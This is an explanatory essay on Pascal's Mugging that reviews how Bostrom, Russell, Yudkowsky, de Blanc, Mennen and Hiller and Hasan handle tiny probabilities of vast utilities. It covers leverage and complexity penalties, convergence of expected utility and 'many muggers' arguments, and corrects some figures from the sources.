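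Baumann's reply faces a harder problem, because Pascal has already given some credence to the mugger having unlimited powers. A mugger who can and will keep any promise will keep a promise of 10¹⁸ days, or of 10¹⁰⁰ days. So if Pascal's credence that he faces such a mugger is still 10⁻¹⁶ after he hears the offer, p(m) can never be lower than 10⁻¹⁶, and Pascal should pay for any promise of more than 10¹⁶ days.

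Pascal could treat the size of the offer as evidence that the man is lying, without giving unlimited powers a credence of zero. He estimated 10⁻¹⁶ before he knew what the man would promise, so he can lower it afterwards. To refuse 1,000 quadrillion days, he has to lower it to 10⁻¹⁸ or less, which makes sense only if a liar is at least a hundred times more likely to name that figure than a real Operator is. If the mugger adds three zeros, that ratio must be at least a hundred thousand. It is plausible that liars exaggerate, but much less obvious that the evidence of lying always grows as fast as the promised reward.

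*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that Baumann does little to justify the fall in credence, beyond calling a probability independent of the prize "extremely implausible". It also argues, mistakenly, that no credence can cover every promise in advance, because if each of infinitely many possible payouts has a positive probability, the total must be 1 or infinity, and both are ridiculous. Infinitely many positive numbers can have a small sum: 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on comes to 1/2. Pascal can therefore have a sensible credence that the mugger will keep whatever promise he makes. His error is to keep that credence unchanged after hearing the promise. The formal penalties on large claims proposed in response to Yudkowsky's mugger are attempts to justify a steep enough fall in credence.

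Even a steep fall would not protect an agent with infinite stakes, which would still need a credence of zero or an infinitesimal one.

### Planning for tomorrow's muggers

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues the story and looks for a different defence. Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about the wonderful deal he has just made. Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers preys on people with unbounded utility functions. They ask for a credence and then offer whatever makes the deal attractive. At this rate, Arnauld says, Pascal will lose his wallet again tomorrow. Pascal is delighted at the prospect of another surplus.

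Arnauld persuades Pascal to decide now how to respond. Pascal will choose the plan with the highest expected utility given his current credences and bind himself to follow it. He is trying to make the best choice in advance, not to discourage muggers by committing himself to refuse.

If Pascal could rely on himself to reason correctly, planning would change nothing. He knows that tomorrow's mugger may look more or less honest than today's, and he already has a credence for each possible appearance. When he meets the man, he should adopt the credence that fits what he sees, which is called updating by conditionalization. If that credence is p, the mugger offers u days, and p × u is greater than 1, then accepting is the better option whether Pascal evaluates it today or tomorrow.

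But Pascal may get p wrong, because people are bad at judging very small probabilities, and a small mistake can greatly change the value of the offer. If the offer is 10¹⁸ days, a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ makes it worth 100 units, and a credence of 10⁻¹⁹ makes it worth 0.1.

Russell begins with a very simple model. On the evidence of their appearance, half of the muggers have a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ of being honest, and the other half have a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Pascal cannot tell them apart, so his guess is no better than a coin toss. Whatever he guesses, the probability that the mugger is honest is the average of the two, 5.0005 × 10⁻¹⁷. (Russell prints 5.005 × 10⁻¹⁷, a slip that makes no difference to the argument.)

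Suppose the mugger offers a prize that looks like a 50% return. If Pascal guesses a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which seem to be worth 1.5 units. At the average probability they are worth only 0.75 units, less than the wallet is worth. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse, even though he knows the deal will look good at the time. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10²⁰ days to make the deal look equally good. At the average probability these are worth about 7,500 units, so Pascal should plan to accept.

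Pascal objects that if he knows his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and keep his credence at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. A mugger offering a 50% expected return would then have to promise about 3 × 10¹⁶ days, and that expected return would be real. More generally, Pascal could treat his estimates as evidence and correct for how reliable they are. Arnauld grants this for the simple model. But in real life Pascal's impressions of people are somewhat informative, so he should give them some weight, and he could misjudge how much.

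The simple model also gives him little protection, because it only roughly halves the value of an offer when his guess is too high. A deal that seemed worth 100 units is still worth about 50.

### Errors measured in powers of ten

To make the errors larger and more realistic, Russell measures probabilities by their log odds, log₁₀(p/(1 − p)). For a tiny probability written as a power of ten, the log odds almost equal the exponent, so 10⁻¹⁶ has log odds of about −16. Russell assumes Pascal's errors on this scale follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the correct value. Pascal's estimate is then as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

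Errors that cancel out on this scale still raise the average probability. The average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, well above the middle value, because the overestimate adds far more than the underestimate takes away. Arnauld gives this as a reason to expect people to overestimate tiny probabilities.

In Arnauld's example, Pascal initially expects log odds of about −16, with a standard deviation of 2, so he is about 95% confident that the correct probability lies between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹². His estimates have a standard deviation of 3. If he meets a mugger and estimates a probability of 10⁻¹², Arnauld says he should cut that estimate by a factor of 225. He should then refuse an offer that seems to return 100 times the value of his wallet, but accept one that seems to return 1,000 times.

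The distributions that Russell states do not give this factor. Weighing Pascal's initial expectation of −16 against his estimate of −12, according to how precise each is, puts the most likely log odds at about −14.8. This is nearly 600 times less probable than his estimate, which supports Arnauld. But expected utility depends on the average probability, and the small chance that the correct value is much higher dominates the average. With a remaining standard deviation of about 1.7 (a variance of 36/13), the average is higher than the middle value by ½ × ln(10) × 36/13, or about 3.2 powers of ten. It comes to 2.6 × 10⁻¹², so Pascal should raise his estimate slightly. The same calculation changes the other factors that Russell reports:

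| Pascal's estimate | Adjustment Russell reports | Adjustment his stated distributions imply |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | Divide by about 5,000 | Divide by about 9 |
| 10⁻¹² | Divide by 225 | Multiply by about 2.6 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | Multiply by about 1,500 | Multiply by about 900,000 |

Pascal should still lower his highest estimates and raise his lowest ones, but he should lower only those above about 4 × 10⁻¹². The model therefore protects him much less than Arnauld thinks. Arnauld cites the uneven effect of errors as a reason for caution, but it also means that the correct probability could be far higher than a low estimate.

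### Refusing the honest-looking mugger

Pascal draws the peculiar conclusion that, among muggers who claim to be magicians from another dimension, he will turn down those who seem especially honest and pay those who seem especially dishonest. Arnauld admits that this plan does not completely reassure him.

Part of the explanation is that extreme estimates are more likely to be mistaken. Pascal has probably overestimated a mugger who seems surprisingly honest and underestimated one who seems surprisingly dishonest. The other part is that the mugger adjusts the prize to Pascal's estimate, since a man who seems less honest has to promise more to make the deal look equally good.

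Suppose two muggers each offer what looks like a fivefold return. Pascal estimates the first man's honesty at 10⁻¹⁰, so the man promises 5 × 10¹⁰ days. After the ninefold cut, the offer is worth about half a unit, and Pascal refuses. He estimates the second man's honesty at 10⁻²⁰, so this man promises 5 × 10²⁰ days. After the correction, that offer is worth about 4.5 million units, and Pascal pays. He still thinks the first man is more than a thousand times as likely to be honest, but he pays the second because that man has promised ten billion times as much.

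The plan is therefore less absurd than it sounds, but it is easy to exploit. A gang that knew about it could send the members who look least trustworthy, and they could promise more days without giving anything up.

Planning for error changes how large a promise must be before Pascal pays, but a large enough promise still works. Whatever correction he applies, his probability q stays above zero, so an offer of more than 1/q days is worth more to him than his wallet. If he divides all his estimates by 225, the mugger can multiply the promise by 225. Arnauld concedes that a correction of this kind is always finite. Russell's models also leave out Baumann's point, because they keep the estimate of the mugger's honesty the same however large the promise becomes. If Pascal's credence fell quickly enough as the promise grew, that could protect him with or without a correction for error.

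Correcting a probability estimate is more useful when no mugger can raise the stakes in response. Arnauld imagines twenty-first-century donors choosing between nets that ward off deadly fevers and a speculative project to build magical machines, which would help far more people if it worked. Suppose the machines look five times better than the nets in expectation, but the donors have reason to think they have overestimated the chance of success tenfold. Correcting for this makes the machines half as good as the nets, so the donors should buy the nets. Arnauld expects such donors to overestimate long shots, but Pascal reminds him that a surprisingly low estimate may need raising.

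At the end, Arnauld asks how confident Pascal is about his utilities. Pascal has assumed that every extra happy day is worth as much as the last, and he could be wrong. Doubting this assumption would give him only limited protection. If he were 99% sure that additional days eventually stop mattering, and averaged over the two possibilities, the mugger could compensate by promising a hundred times as many days.

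## Yudkowsky's mugger: how fast belief should fall as the threat grows

Bostrom's Pascal loses his wallet partly because he commits to a credence before he hears the promise. The victim in the original version of the problem doesn't make this mistake. In *Pascal's Mugging: Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The stranger is claiming that our world is a computer simulation and that he has access to the larger universe where it runs. The victim hears the number first and can then lower their credence as far as they like. Yudkowsky asks whether the standard formal rule for setting credences would lower it far enough.

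### A short name for a huge number

The computer scientist Donald Knuth devised the arrow notation. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3³, which is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Four arrows can be explained with a sequence that starts with 3, in which each later number is a tower of threes whose height is the previous number. The second number is 3↑↑3 and the third is 3↑↑↑3. The number in the threat, 3↑↑↑↑3, is in position 3↑↑↑3. By comparison, the known universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

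An agent's prior is its credence in a hypothesis before it looks at the evidence. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, bases a hypothesis's prior on its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Every extra bit halves the prior, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, points out that evidence can easily overcome odds like these. Anyone who tosses a coin 20 times and writes down the results ends up believing in a sequence that was just as improbable beforehand.

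The stranger's story is much more complex than it sounds, because a full description would have to include the laws of the outer universe and the workings of the stranger's mind. This complexity makes the story less probable, which helps against moderately large threats. The table shows how complex the story must be for the expected number of deaths to fall to one.

| People threatened | Complexity needed |
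|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 60 bits |
| 10¹⁰⁰ (a googol) | 332 bits |
| 10 to the power of a googol (a googolplex) | About 3.3 googol bits |
| 3↑↑↑3 | About 1.6 times a tower of 7,625,597,484,986 threes |

The story could well take more than 332 bits, but it must take far fewer than a googol, because a very short program can compute a googolplex. Suppose the story takes a million bits and the number another hundred. The prior is then about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰⁶⁰, and multiplying a googolplex by it removes only 301,060 of the googolplex's googol zeros. The harm can grow far faster than the credence falls because the prior depends only on the program's length, not on its running time or memory use.

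Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's version obscures this because its promise of 10¹⁸ happy days is too small. He would put the chance that a random stranger has the power to deliver them below 10⁻¹⁸. To overcome a complexity penalty, a mugger needs a number built by at least two exponentiations, such as a googolplex.

Yudkowsky posed the puzzle as a problem for an artificial intelligence that reasons by some computable approximation of Solomonoff induction. A person would dismiss the stranger's threat, but a machine has no common sense outside its program to overrule the result. Even if the machine also assigned some probability to paying causing the deaths, that probability would have to cancel almost perfectly with the probability that refusing would cause them, or the difference would outweigh every other consideration in its decision.

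Yudkowsky considered an extra penalty on hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. This would stop the mugger, but it would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing than real galaxies. He called the penalty a hack and asked whether it was true.

### Divergence without a mugger

Peter de Blanc, a mathematician who had discussed the puzzle with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that a complexity prior can cause trouble even if nobody makes a threat. In the model of de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, an agent gives an unknown environment an input and values the output it gets back. Inputs and outputs are whole numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. The theorem has three conditions:

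- The agent gives positive credence to every computable function that fits the results so far.
- A program can calculate a positive lower limit on each of these credences.
- The agent's utility is unbounded, and its absolute size never falls below some unbounded function that a program can calculate.

The expected utility of k has one term for each hypothesis, and de Blanc shows that the sum does not converge.

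The proof starts by numbering all possible programs. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for input k, ignoring programs that never finish. No program can compute B or even an upper bound for it. Suppose a computable function F were always larger than B. Then some program could find its own number in the list, p, and output F(p). Since this program is among the first p, B(p) would be at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption that F is always larger. A slight extension shows that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

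De Blanc then turns the program behind each B(n) into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis matches all the known results, and for input k it predicts an outcome whose utility has an absolute value of at least B(n). Because this conversion is mechanical, a program can calculate a number q(n) such that the agent's credence in the hypothesis is at least 1/q(n). B(n) exceeds q(n) infinitely often, and each time it does, credence times utility has an absolute value of at least 1. The expected utility sum therefore has infinitely many terms of at least that size, so it cannot converge.

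The proof doesn't involve a mugger, so k could stand for something as ordinary as trying a new restaurant. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment repeatedly and compares long-term policies. If utility is unbounded above, the expected utility of every policy is either +∞ or undefined. If it is unbounded below, the expected utility is −∞ or undefined, and if it is unbounded in both directions, it is always undefined. An agent that assigns finite utility to every outcome can therefore be as unable to choose as one with an absorbing infinity.

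The theorem does not quite cover Yudkowsky's victim. De Blanc's agent values only what it perceives, which he compares to caring about how one perceives family and friends instead of about the people themselves. The 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people would die where the victim could never see them. De Blanc says that for an agent that cares about such people, whether expected utility converges depends on the agent's utility function, though he thinks his argument might extend to some of these cases.

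De Blanc lists several other ways to avoid the problem, the simplest of which is to bound utility. The agent could also rule out some computable environments in advance, or have a utility function that no program can compute. His example of such a function values a history by its Kolmogorov complexity. This utility has no upper limit, but it grows slowly enough for expected utility to stay finite under the prior he uses as an illustration.

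### A penalty for having too much influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for credence to fall much faster. If one person decides the fate of N people, and each fate depends on only one such decision, at most about one person in N can have that role. So before looking at the evidence, an agent should put its chance of having the role at about 1/N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. His own version lets up to ten people decide each fate, on up to ten occasions, which raises the limit to 100/N without changing the argument.

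The expected number of deaths from refusing is now the credence times the stakes, or (1/N) × N = 1. This is true whether N is a million, a googolplex or 3↑↑↑↑3, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* preferred a credence that falls in exact proportion as the promised reward grows, and Hanson's argument gives a reason for this that doesn't depend on wanting to keep the money.

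If the probability of a threat to N people falls as 1/N, the agent still expects to save one life for five dollars, which is a bargain. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the agent haggles the mugger down to a penny for 1/500 as many lives and pays. The probability is 500 times higher for the smaller number, so the agent expects to save one life for a penny. A 1/N penalty also doesn't make expected utility converge. If the agent considers a threat to N people, another to N + 1 and so on, each adds 1 to the total, which grows without limit.

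Yudkowsky therefore combines the two penalties. If a hypothesis takes K bits to describe and gives the agent influence over N people, its prior is about 2⁻ᴷ × 1/N. Multiplying this prior by N gives 2⁻ᴷ expected lives. For a story of 332 bits, that is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of a life, which is worth less than a penny. The values of 2⁻ᴷ for all hypotheses add up to at most 1, so the total expected lives should converge.

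He is less sure what kind of world would make these credences accurate. His best suggestion is a multiverse containing every computable universe, where simpler universes have a larger share of reality and each universe divides its share among its parts. He calls what is being divided "magical reality fluid", a deliberately bad name to keep him from mistaking it for an explanation.

### When the sky opens

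The leverage penalty is so severe that almost no evidence could overcome it. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger responds to a refusal by tearing a hole in the sky. The agent agrees that the mugger has extraordinary powers but still refuses to believe that he will save a googolplex people. The agent's prior for that claim was one in a googolplex, so it would need about a googol bits of evidence to believe it, which is more than any human being can take in. Long before it had that much evidence, it would be more likely that the agent's neurons had rearranged themselves at random to produce the experience.

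Yudkowsky's second example is more damaging because it involves no magic. A physicist discovers simple equations that account for dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. People alive today could prevent that future by destroying civilisation, so they have enormous leverage if the equations are correct. The agent must reject the equations, however well they fit the data, only because of what they imply.

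The penalty causes no such problem when the stakes are smaller. Suppose the reachable universe could one day support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that its future depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. Yudkowsky puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at around 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence would overcome that prior, and a person gets far more by looking around a room. The penalty therefore does not require people to doubt that they live at an important time.

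The agent may also respond to evidence without believing the mugger. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he is lying. The agent's credence rises from 1/N to a billion over N, and multiplying by N gives a billion expected lives. The agent therefore hands over the five dollars while remaining almost certain that they will do no good. The mugger can no longer raise the expected value just by making claims; he has to produce stronger evidence. The agent also has to allow for trickery. If one fraud in a thousand could produce the same effect, seeing it favours the mugger's claim by at most a thousand to one.

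That calculation leaves out the complexity penalty. For a story of 332 bits, evidence of a billion to one raises the expected benefit from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of a life to 10⁻⁹¹, and the agent should still refuse. For the payment to be worth one expected life, the evidence would have to be about 10¹⁰⁰ to one. Evidence that strong is attainable, since a record of 332 coin tosses provides as much for the sequence that came up.

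Yudkowsky finds it suspicious to pay while claiming such a tiny credence. If the sky opened, he says, he would conclude that his prior was wrong and listen carefully to the mugger. The mugger replies that no lifetime of experience could favour his story by more than 10 to the power of 10²⁶ to one. If Yudkowsky would take him seriously after seeing such evidence, Yudkowsky's credence now must be at least one divided by that number, which is easily large enough for the 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake to outweigh the story's improbability. Yudkowsky admits that his position is incoherent, but argues that a reasoner with limited computing power cannot work out everything its beliefs imply. He says such a reasoner may revise its prior when it sees the evidence, but not because someone asks it to imagine seeing it.

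This is reasonable advice for people, who discover mistakes in their assumptions. It is incomplete as a rule for an ideal agent because it does not specify how much the prior should change. Yudkowsky still called the combined penalty his best current idea, but he described the problem as "semi-open" and then, in an edit, as "wide-open".

One commenter on Mennen's *Against the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Penalty* (2017) defends the tiny credence by asking what evidence would be more likely if the mugger could harm 3↑↑↑3 people than if he could harm only 10¹⁰⁰. A hole in the sky would be no more likely. Seeing all 3↑↑↑3 victims would be more likely, but that evidence would also be strong enough to overcome the prior. This explains why a demonstration of power leaves the exact number in doubt. But if the evidence cannot distinguish the two claims, their relative credence depends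 on the prior, and a complexity prior does not make the larger claim anything like 3↑↑↑3 times less probable. The commenter also compares the claim to one ticket in a vast lottery, but the tickets do not have equal chances under a complexity prior, because it treats numbers with short descriptions as much more likely than most.

### Copies who choose alike

Alex Mennen's own objection is to what he calls the linear utility hypothesis, the assumption that a life adds the same value whatever else exists in the universe. On that assumption, 3↑↑↑3 deaths are 3↑↑↑3 times as bad as one. Mennen tries to avoid the leverage penalty by imagining a world with 3↑↑↑3 copies of the agent, all threatened with death by genuine muggers. No copy has unusual influence over the others, but they all reason alike, so the agent's choice of policy determines what happens to all of them.

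Another commenter pointed out that the agent must also consider equally large worlds where the muggers are frauds. Mennen accepted this and works through the consequences in *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*. If such a world contains N = 3↑↑↑3 copies of the agent, and frauds try to mug one copy in ten billion, then under a policy of paying, N × 10⁻¹⁰ copies lose five dollars each. Both the deaths and the losses now grow with N, so N cancels out when the agent compares them. Worlds full of frauds are much more probable than worlds full of genuine muggers, so the agent should refuse.

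But there could also be N² copies, of whom N meet a genuine mugger who controls the fates of N others. That puts N² lives at stake and favours paying. A world with N² copies who all meet frauds favours refusing again, but one with N³ copies can tip the decision back to paying. Mennen compares this to the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., which doesn't converge. Grouping its terms in pairs seems to give 0, while setting the first term aside and pairing the rest seems to give 1. Likewise, the agent's decision depends on which possibility it considers last. For the same reason, Mennen rejects the view that people who accept linear utility should just pay the mugger.

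The leverage penalty also depends on how an agent reasons about its own place in the world. Under the self-indication assumption, a world is more probable in proportion to the number of people in the agent's position. The chance that a mugger is honest is then the expected number of people who meet honest muggers, divided by the expected number who meet anyone making the claim. If the expected population is infinite, this ratio may be undefined. The self-sampling assumption instead treats the agent as a random member of some group within each world. With a suitable group, it gives a chance of about 1/(3↑↑↑3), as Hanson's argument requires.

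Mennen argues that linear utility fits the self-indication assumption better. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one person exists and a 50% chance that two do, and everyone who exists can bet on which is true. If there are two people, a bet on two pays out twice, once to each person, so someone who adds up everyone's gains and losses should be willing to risk up to $2 to win $1 on that bet. An agent that gave the two-person world a probability of 2/3, as self-indication implies, would bet the same way.

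Expected utility would converge if all the experiences in the universe had a fixed total weight, which Mennen calls a finite measure. Suppose the total is 1 and the agent thinks its own weight is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Nobody could then control more than 10¹⁰⁰ times the agent's weight. A mugger who claims to control 3↑↑↑3 times the agent's weight implies that this weight is at most 1/(3↑↑↑3). The agent refuses if its credence in that is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

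Yudkowsky's reality fluid would provide a measure of this kind. But Mennen sees no strong reason to believe that one exists, and if the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, there may be no natural way to give its regions different weights. An agent could choose its own weights, but it would care more about some people than others merely because of where they are. A finite measure also bounds utility, since the total can never exceed the weight available.

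### An infinite number of victims

If the stranger threatens infinitely many people, the leverage penalty seems to become 1/∞, or 0. Since 0 × ∞ counts as 0, the agent ignores the threat. With a graded infinity such as Chen and Rubio's ω, the penalty becomes 1/ω and the expected number of victims is 1. The complexity penalty reduces this to 2⁻ᴷ, the same as for a finite threat. Evidence that favours the story by L to one raises it to L × 2⁻ᴷ, which is still finite. An agent with infinite disvalue would then refuse a threat made without evidence and respond to evidence in proportion to its strength, which is much better than giving up anything for any reduction in risk.

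But Hanson's counting argument does not justify this step. It relies on the fact that only a few people in a finite population can decide the fate of nearly everyone, whereas everyone in an infinite population can decide the fate of infinitely many people without overlap. Suppose the people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Person 1 controls everyone with an odd number, person 2 controls 2, 6, 10 and so on, person 3 controls 4, 12, 20 and so on, and the pattern continues. Each person then controls infinitely many others, and each fate depends on only one person, so infinite influence is no longer rare. A graded infinity could distinguish these groups by size, but the sizes, like Ord's sums, would depend on the order in which people were numbered. Yudkowsky makes the argument only for finite networks of causes and suggests that infinity itself may be the problem.

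The penalty also depends on the number of victims, so it offers no obvious protection against a threat to make one person suffer forever. The agent would have to count moments of suffering instead of people and then explain why influence over so many moments of a single life is improbable.

*What Is So Wrong with the Dogmatic Solution to Recklessness?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends zero credence more directly, arguing that an agent should be certain that a mugger who claims infinite powers is lying or mistaken. The post treats it as obvious that refusing to pay is rational, and considers dogmatism the most promising way to justify refusing, given the difficulties Beckstead and Thomas found with the alternatives. It concedes that penalising large stakes could still leave an agent taking some long shots. Because the argument starts from the desired verdict, Yudkowsky's question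 about the computing penalty applies here too, which is whether a solution that gets rid of the problem is also true.

An agent could accept that infinitely many people exist and still give zero credence to the mugger's claim that its five dollars will decide their fate. No observation would clearly distinguish a mugger who can harm infinitely many people from one who can harm 3↑↑↑3, so giving the infinite threat zero credence may not require the agent to ignore any direct evidence.

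Indirect evidence is harder to dismiss. Suppose the dark-energy equations implied that civilisation could continue forever, and adding a finite limit required an extra term that the data did not support. Scientists would normally prefer the simpler equations. An agent with zero credence in having infinite influence would have to insert the extra term, or deny that people's actions now could affect whether civilisation survives. No further data could change its mind. An infinitesimal credence would have the same effect, because finite evidence cannot raise it to an ordinary probability.

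The agent must also be sure of the penalty, or it faces Pascal's Revenge again. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million credence that complexity alone should determine its prior, and that such a prior would give the mugger's infinite story a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Its overall credence in the story is then at least 10⁻¹⁰⁶, which is neither zero nor infinitesimal, so the expected loss is infinite again. Yudkowsky replies to a similar argument about finite threats that general doubt about one's own reasoning cannot raise the probability of every claim, because the total would exceed 1. But a complexity prior favours only claims with short descriptions, and "infinitely many people" has a very short one.

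## Rival muggers: opposite promises and the evidence of a lie

A penalty on large claims is meant to make the mugger's story too improbable to matter. An agent can also resist him by considering what might happen if it keeps its money. Someone else might reward the refusal just as lavishly, and if that is as likely as the mugger keeping his word, the two possibilities cancel out. Hiller and Hasan (2023) defend this answer in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, using a dialogue that picks up Bostrom's story just before Pascal states the odds that lead him to hand over his wallet.

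### A credence for every number of days

This Pascal is more careful than Bostrom's. When the mugger asks how likely he is to deliver on any promise at all, Pascal points out that he might promise a round square cake. The mugger agrees to promise only what is metaphysically possible. Pascal still won't name a lowest credence, because the mugger could always promise something less likely than that. The mugger accepts this and asks for a rule that gives a credence for each number of days of bliss he might promise. Pascal's credence that he will deliver x days is

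1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

This probability is about one in a billion for a single day and one in a trillion for a million days. For x days, it is always below one in x million, so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day.

To value the deal before he hears the promise, Pascal also has to guess what the promise will be. He gives a promise of n days a probability of 1/2ⁿ, which is 1/2 for one day, 1/4 for two days and so on. For each n, he multiplies the number of days by the probability of that promise and by his credence that the mugger will keep it. Adding up the results gives

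Σ n/(2ⁿ × 10⁶ × (n + 1,000)) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹ days

Hiller and Hasan give the sum as about 1 × 10⁻⁹, but it should be about 2 × 10⁻⁹, because the values of n/2ⁿ add up to 2 and the remaining factor is close to 10⁻⁹ in all the terms that matter. Either figure is far too small to justify giving up the wallet.

The mugger then introduces his Boss. She has arranged that if he promises x days, 2ˣ others like him will silently promise the same. He says that each of them is at least as likely to deliver as he is, so Pascal must multiply every term by 2ⁿ. This removes the 2ⁿ from the denominator and leaves

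Σ n/(10⁶ × (n + 1,000))

The terms now rise towards one millionth instead of shrinking, so the sum grows without limit, passing one day after about a million terms. Pascal thinks there is only one chance in 10¹⁸ that the story about the others is serious, but an infinite total divided by 10¹⁸ is still infinite.

Pascal tries a steeper rule, 1/(10⁶ × (2ˣ + 1,000)), which makes the sum finite again. After a further division by 10¹⁶ for his doubts about the others, it comes to about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ days, though the paper prints 10⁻²⁵. But the Boss could respond by sending 4ˣ muggers, and the sum would diverge once more. The mugger complains that Pascal has no reason for the new rule except that it lets him keep his wallet. Pascal admits this and lists his options:

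1. He can set a lowest credence for all promises, and the mugger will promise enough to outweigh it.
2. He can let his credence fall at the same rate as the reward grows, and the Boss's arrangement will make the deal infinitely valuable.
3. He can let it fall faster, changing the rule whenever the mugger adds to his story, which is ad hoc.
4. He can refuse to give any credences, but then he has to explain why he gives them for anything else.

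Letting credence fall as fast as the reward grows is a better defence than Pascal realises. He applies this rule to each mugger's promise separately, and the Boss gets round it by splitting one enormous promise among 2ˣ people. If he applies the rule unchanged to the total on offer, about x × 2ˣ days, the deal is worth less than a millionth of a day however many muggers she sends. As in Bostrom's story, though, the rule fails if he has any fixed credence that the muggers will deliver whatever they promise.

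### A reward for refusing

A Mysterious Stranger suggests to Pascal that if he turns down the mugger's offer of 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss, one of the mugger's companions might give him the same reward precisely because he refused. The mugger calls this outlandish, but it is possible, and he has insisted that nothing possible has a probability of zero. Expected utility theory compares paying with refusing, so Pascal has to count the remote possibilities on both sides. The mugger's trick was to draw attention only to those on one side. Hiller and Hasan call the Stranger's reply the "many muggers" response, after the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager.

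Let a be Pascal's credence that he will receive N days if he pays, and b his credence that he will receive them if he refuses. The wallet is worth 1 unit, so paying is better only if (a − b) × N is greater than 1. If a and b are both 10⁻¹⁶, a reward of 10¹⁸ days adds 100 units to the expected value of each option, so paying only loses him the wallet.

Pascal first suggests that every story which breaks the laws of nature has the same minimal probability. The mugger replies that some of these stories are combinations of others, and a combination should be less likely than its parts. The Stranger therefore claims instead that for every remote outcome of paying, there is an outcome of refusing with the same probability and reward, so Pascal can ignore them all. For example, the wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if Pascal hands it over, or in his own sink if he keeps it.

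Hiller and Hasan still regard ignoring small probabilities as irrational in most cases. Their Pascal worries about the emissions from a single car journey because they are slightly more likely to make the world worse than better. The mugger tries to blur the distinction between such risks and those that cancel out by splitting an ordinary danger into tiny probabilities. He might knock Pascal out at any of countless instants over the next few seconds, each with a negligible probability. The Stranger replies that these probabilities don't cancel out, because stepping back makes the attack less likely at every instant, and Pascal steps back.

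Hiller and Hasan apply the argument to Dylan Balfour's claim that, according to expected utility theory, people should devote even their smallest decisions to the long-term wellbeing of humanity. They say it answers Balfour only where the tiny risks to future people have equally likely opposites, and they think at least some of these risks do.

The argument works best when nobody has made an offer. The mugger boasts that anyone could imagine the next person they meet is him and hand over a wallet in the hope of an unspoken reward. The Stranger answers that people are just as likely to receive bliss from going about their ordinary business. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observes that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause vast suffering in a world that is simulating ours. It might equally prevent that suffering, since nothing connects the keys to one result more than the other. A real mugger breaks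 this symmetry by saying which choice he will reward.

### What the demand reveals

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post thinks the mugger's word should count for something, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The reply is that this mugger claims not to be an ordinary person. If he is telling the truth, what we know about people may not apply to him, and if he isn't, he has started with an outrageous lie for profit.

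Hiller and Hasan go further and argue that the demand is evidence against the mugger's powers. Someone who could grant quadrillions of days of bliss would have little need for the money in Pascal's wallet, but an ordinary swindler would want it. By Bayes' theorem, Pascal's credence in the mugger's powers after the demand should depend on how likely each kind of person was to make it.

Suppose Pascal's credence that the man is a genuine magician who keeps his promises starts at 10⁻¹⁶. Suppose also that such a magician would make this demand with probability 10⁻⁶, and an ordinary person with probability 10⁻³. These figures are only illustrative. His new credence is

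(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶)/(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶ + 10⁻³ × (1 − 10⁻¹⁶)) ≈ 10⁻¹⁹

The demand has made the mugger's claim a thousand times less credible. If we ignore any reward for refusing, his offer of 10¹⁸ days is now worth only 0.1 units, so Pascal should keep his wallet. As with the corrections Russell considers, the mugger can make up for this by promising a thousand times as much, unless the larger promise is stronger evidence of a lie.

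Hiller and Hasan conclude that the mugger's testimony should not increase Pascal's credence in what he says. They are right about the mugger's powers, but the conclusion doesn't follow for the reward he promises. Before the mugger speaks, Pascal might have a credence of 10⁻¹⁵ that the man is a magician of any kind. Perhaps one such magician in a million would reward an unexpected gift of 10 livres with 10¹⁸ days of bliss. Pascal would then have a credence of 10⁻²¹ that handing over his wallet would bring that reward.

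The demand lowers Pascal's credence in the man's powers to 10⁻¹⁸. But a magician who has promised the reward is much more likely to give it than one who has said nothing. If one in ten such magicians would keep the promise, Pascal's credence that paying would bring the reward is 10⁻¹⁹, a hundred times higher than before the demand.

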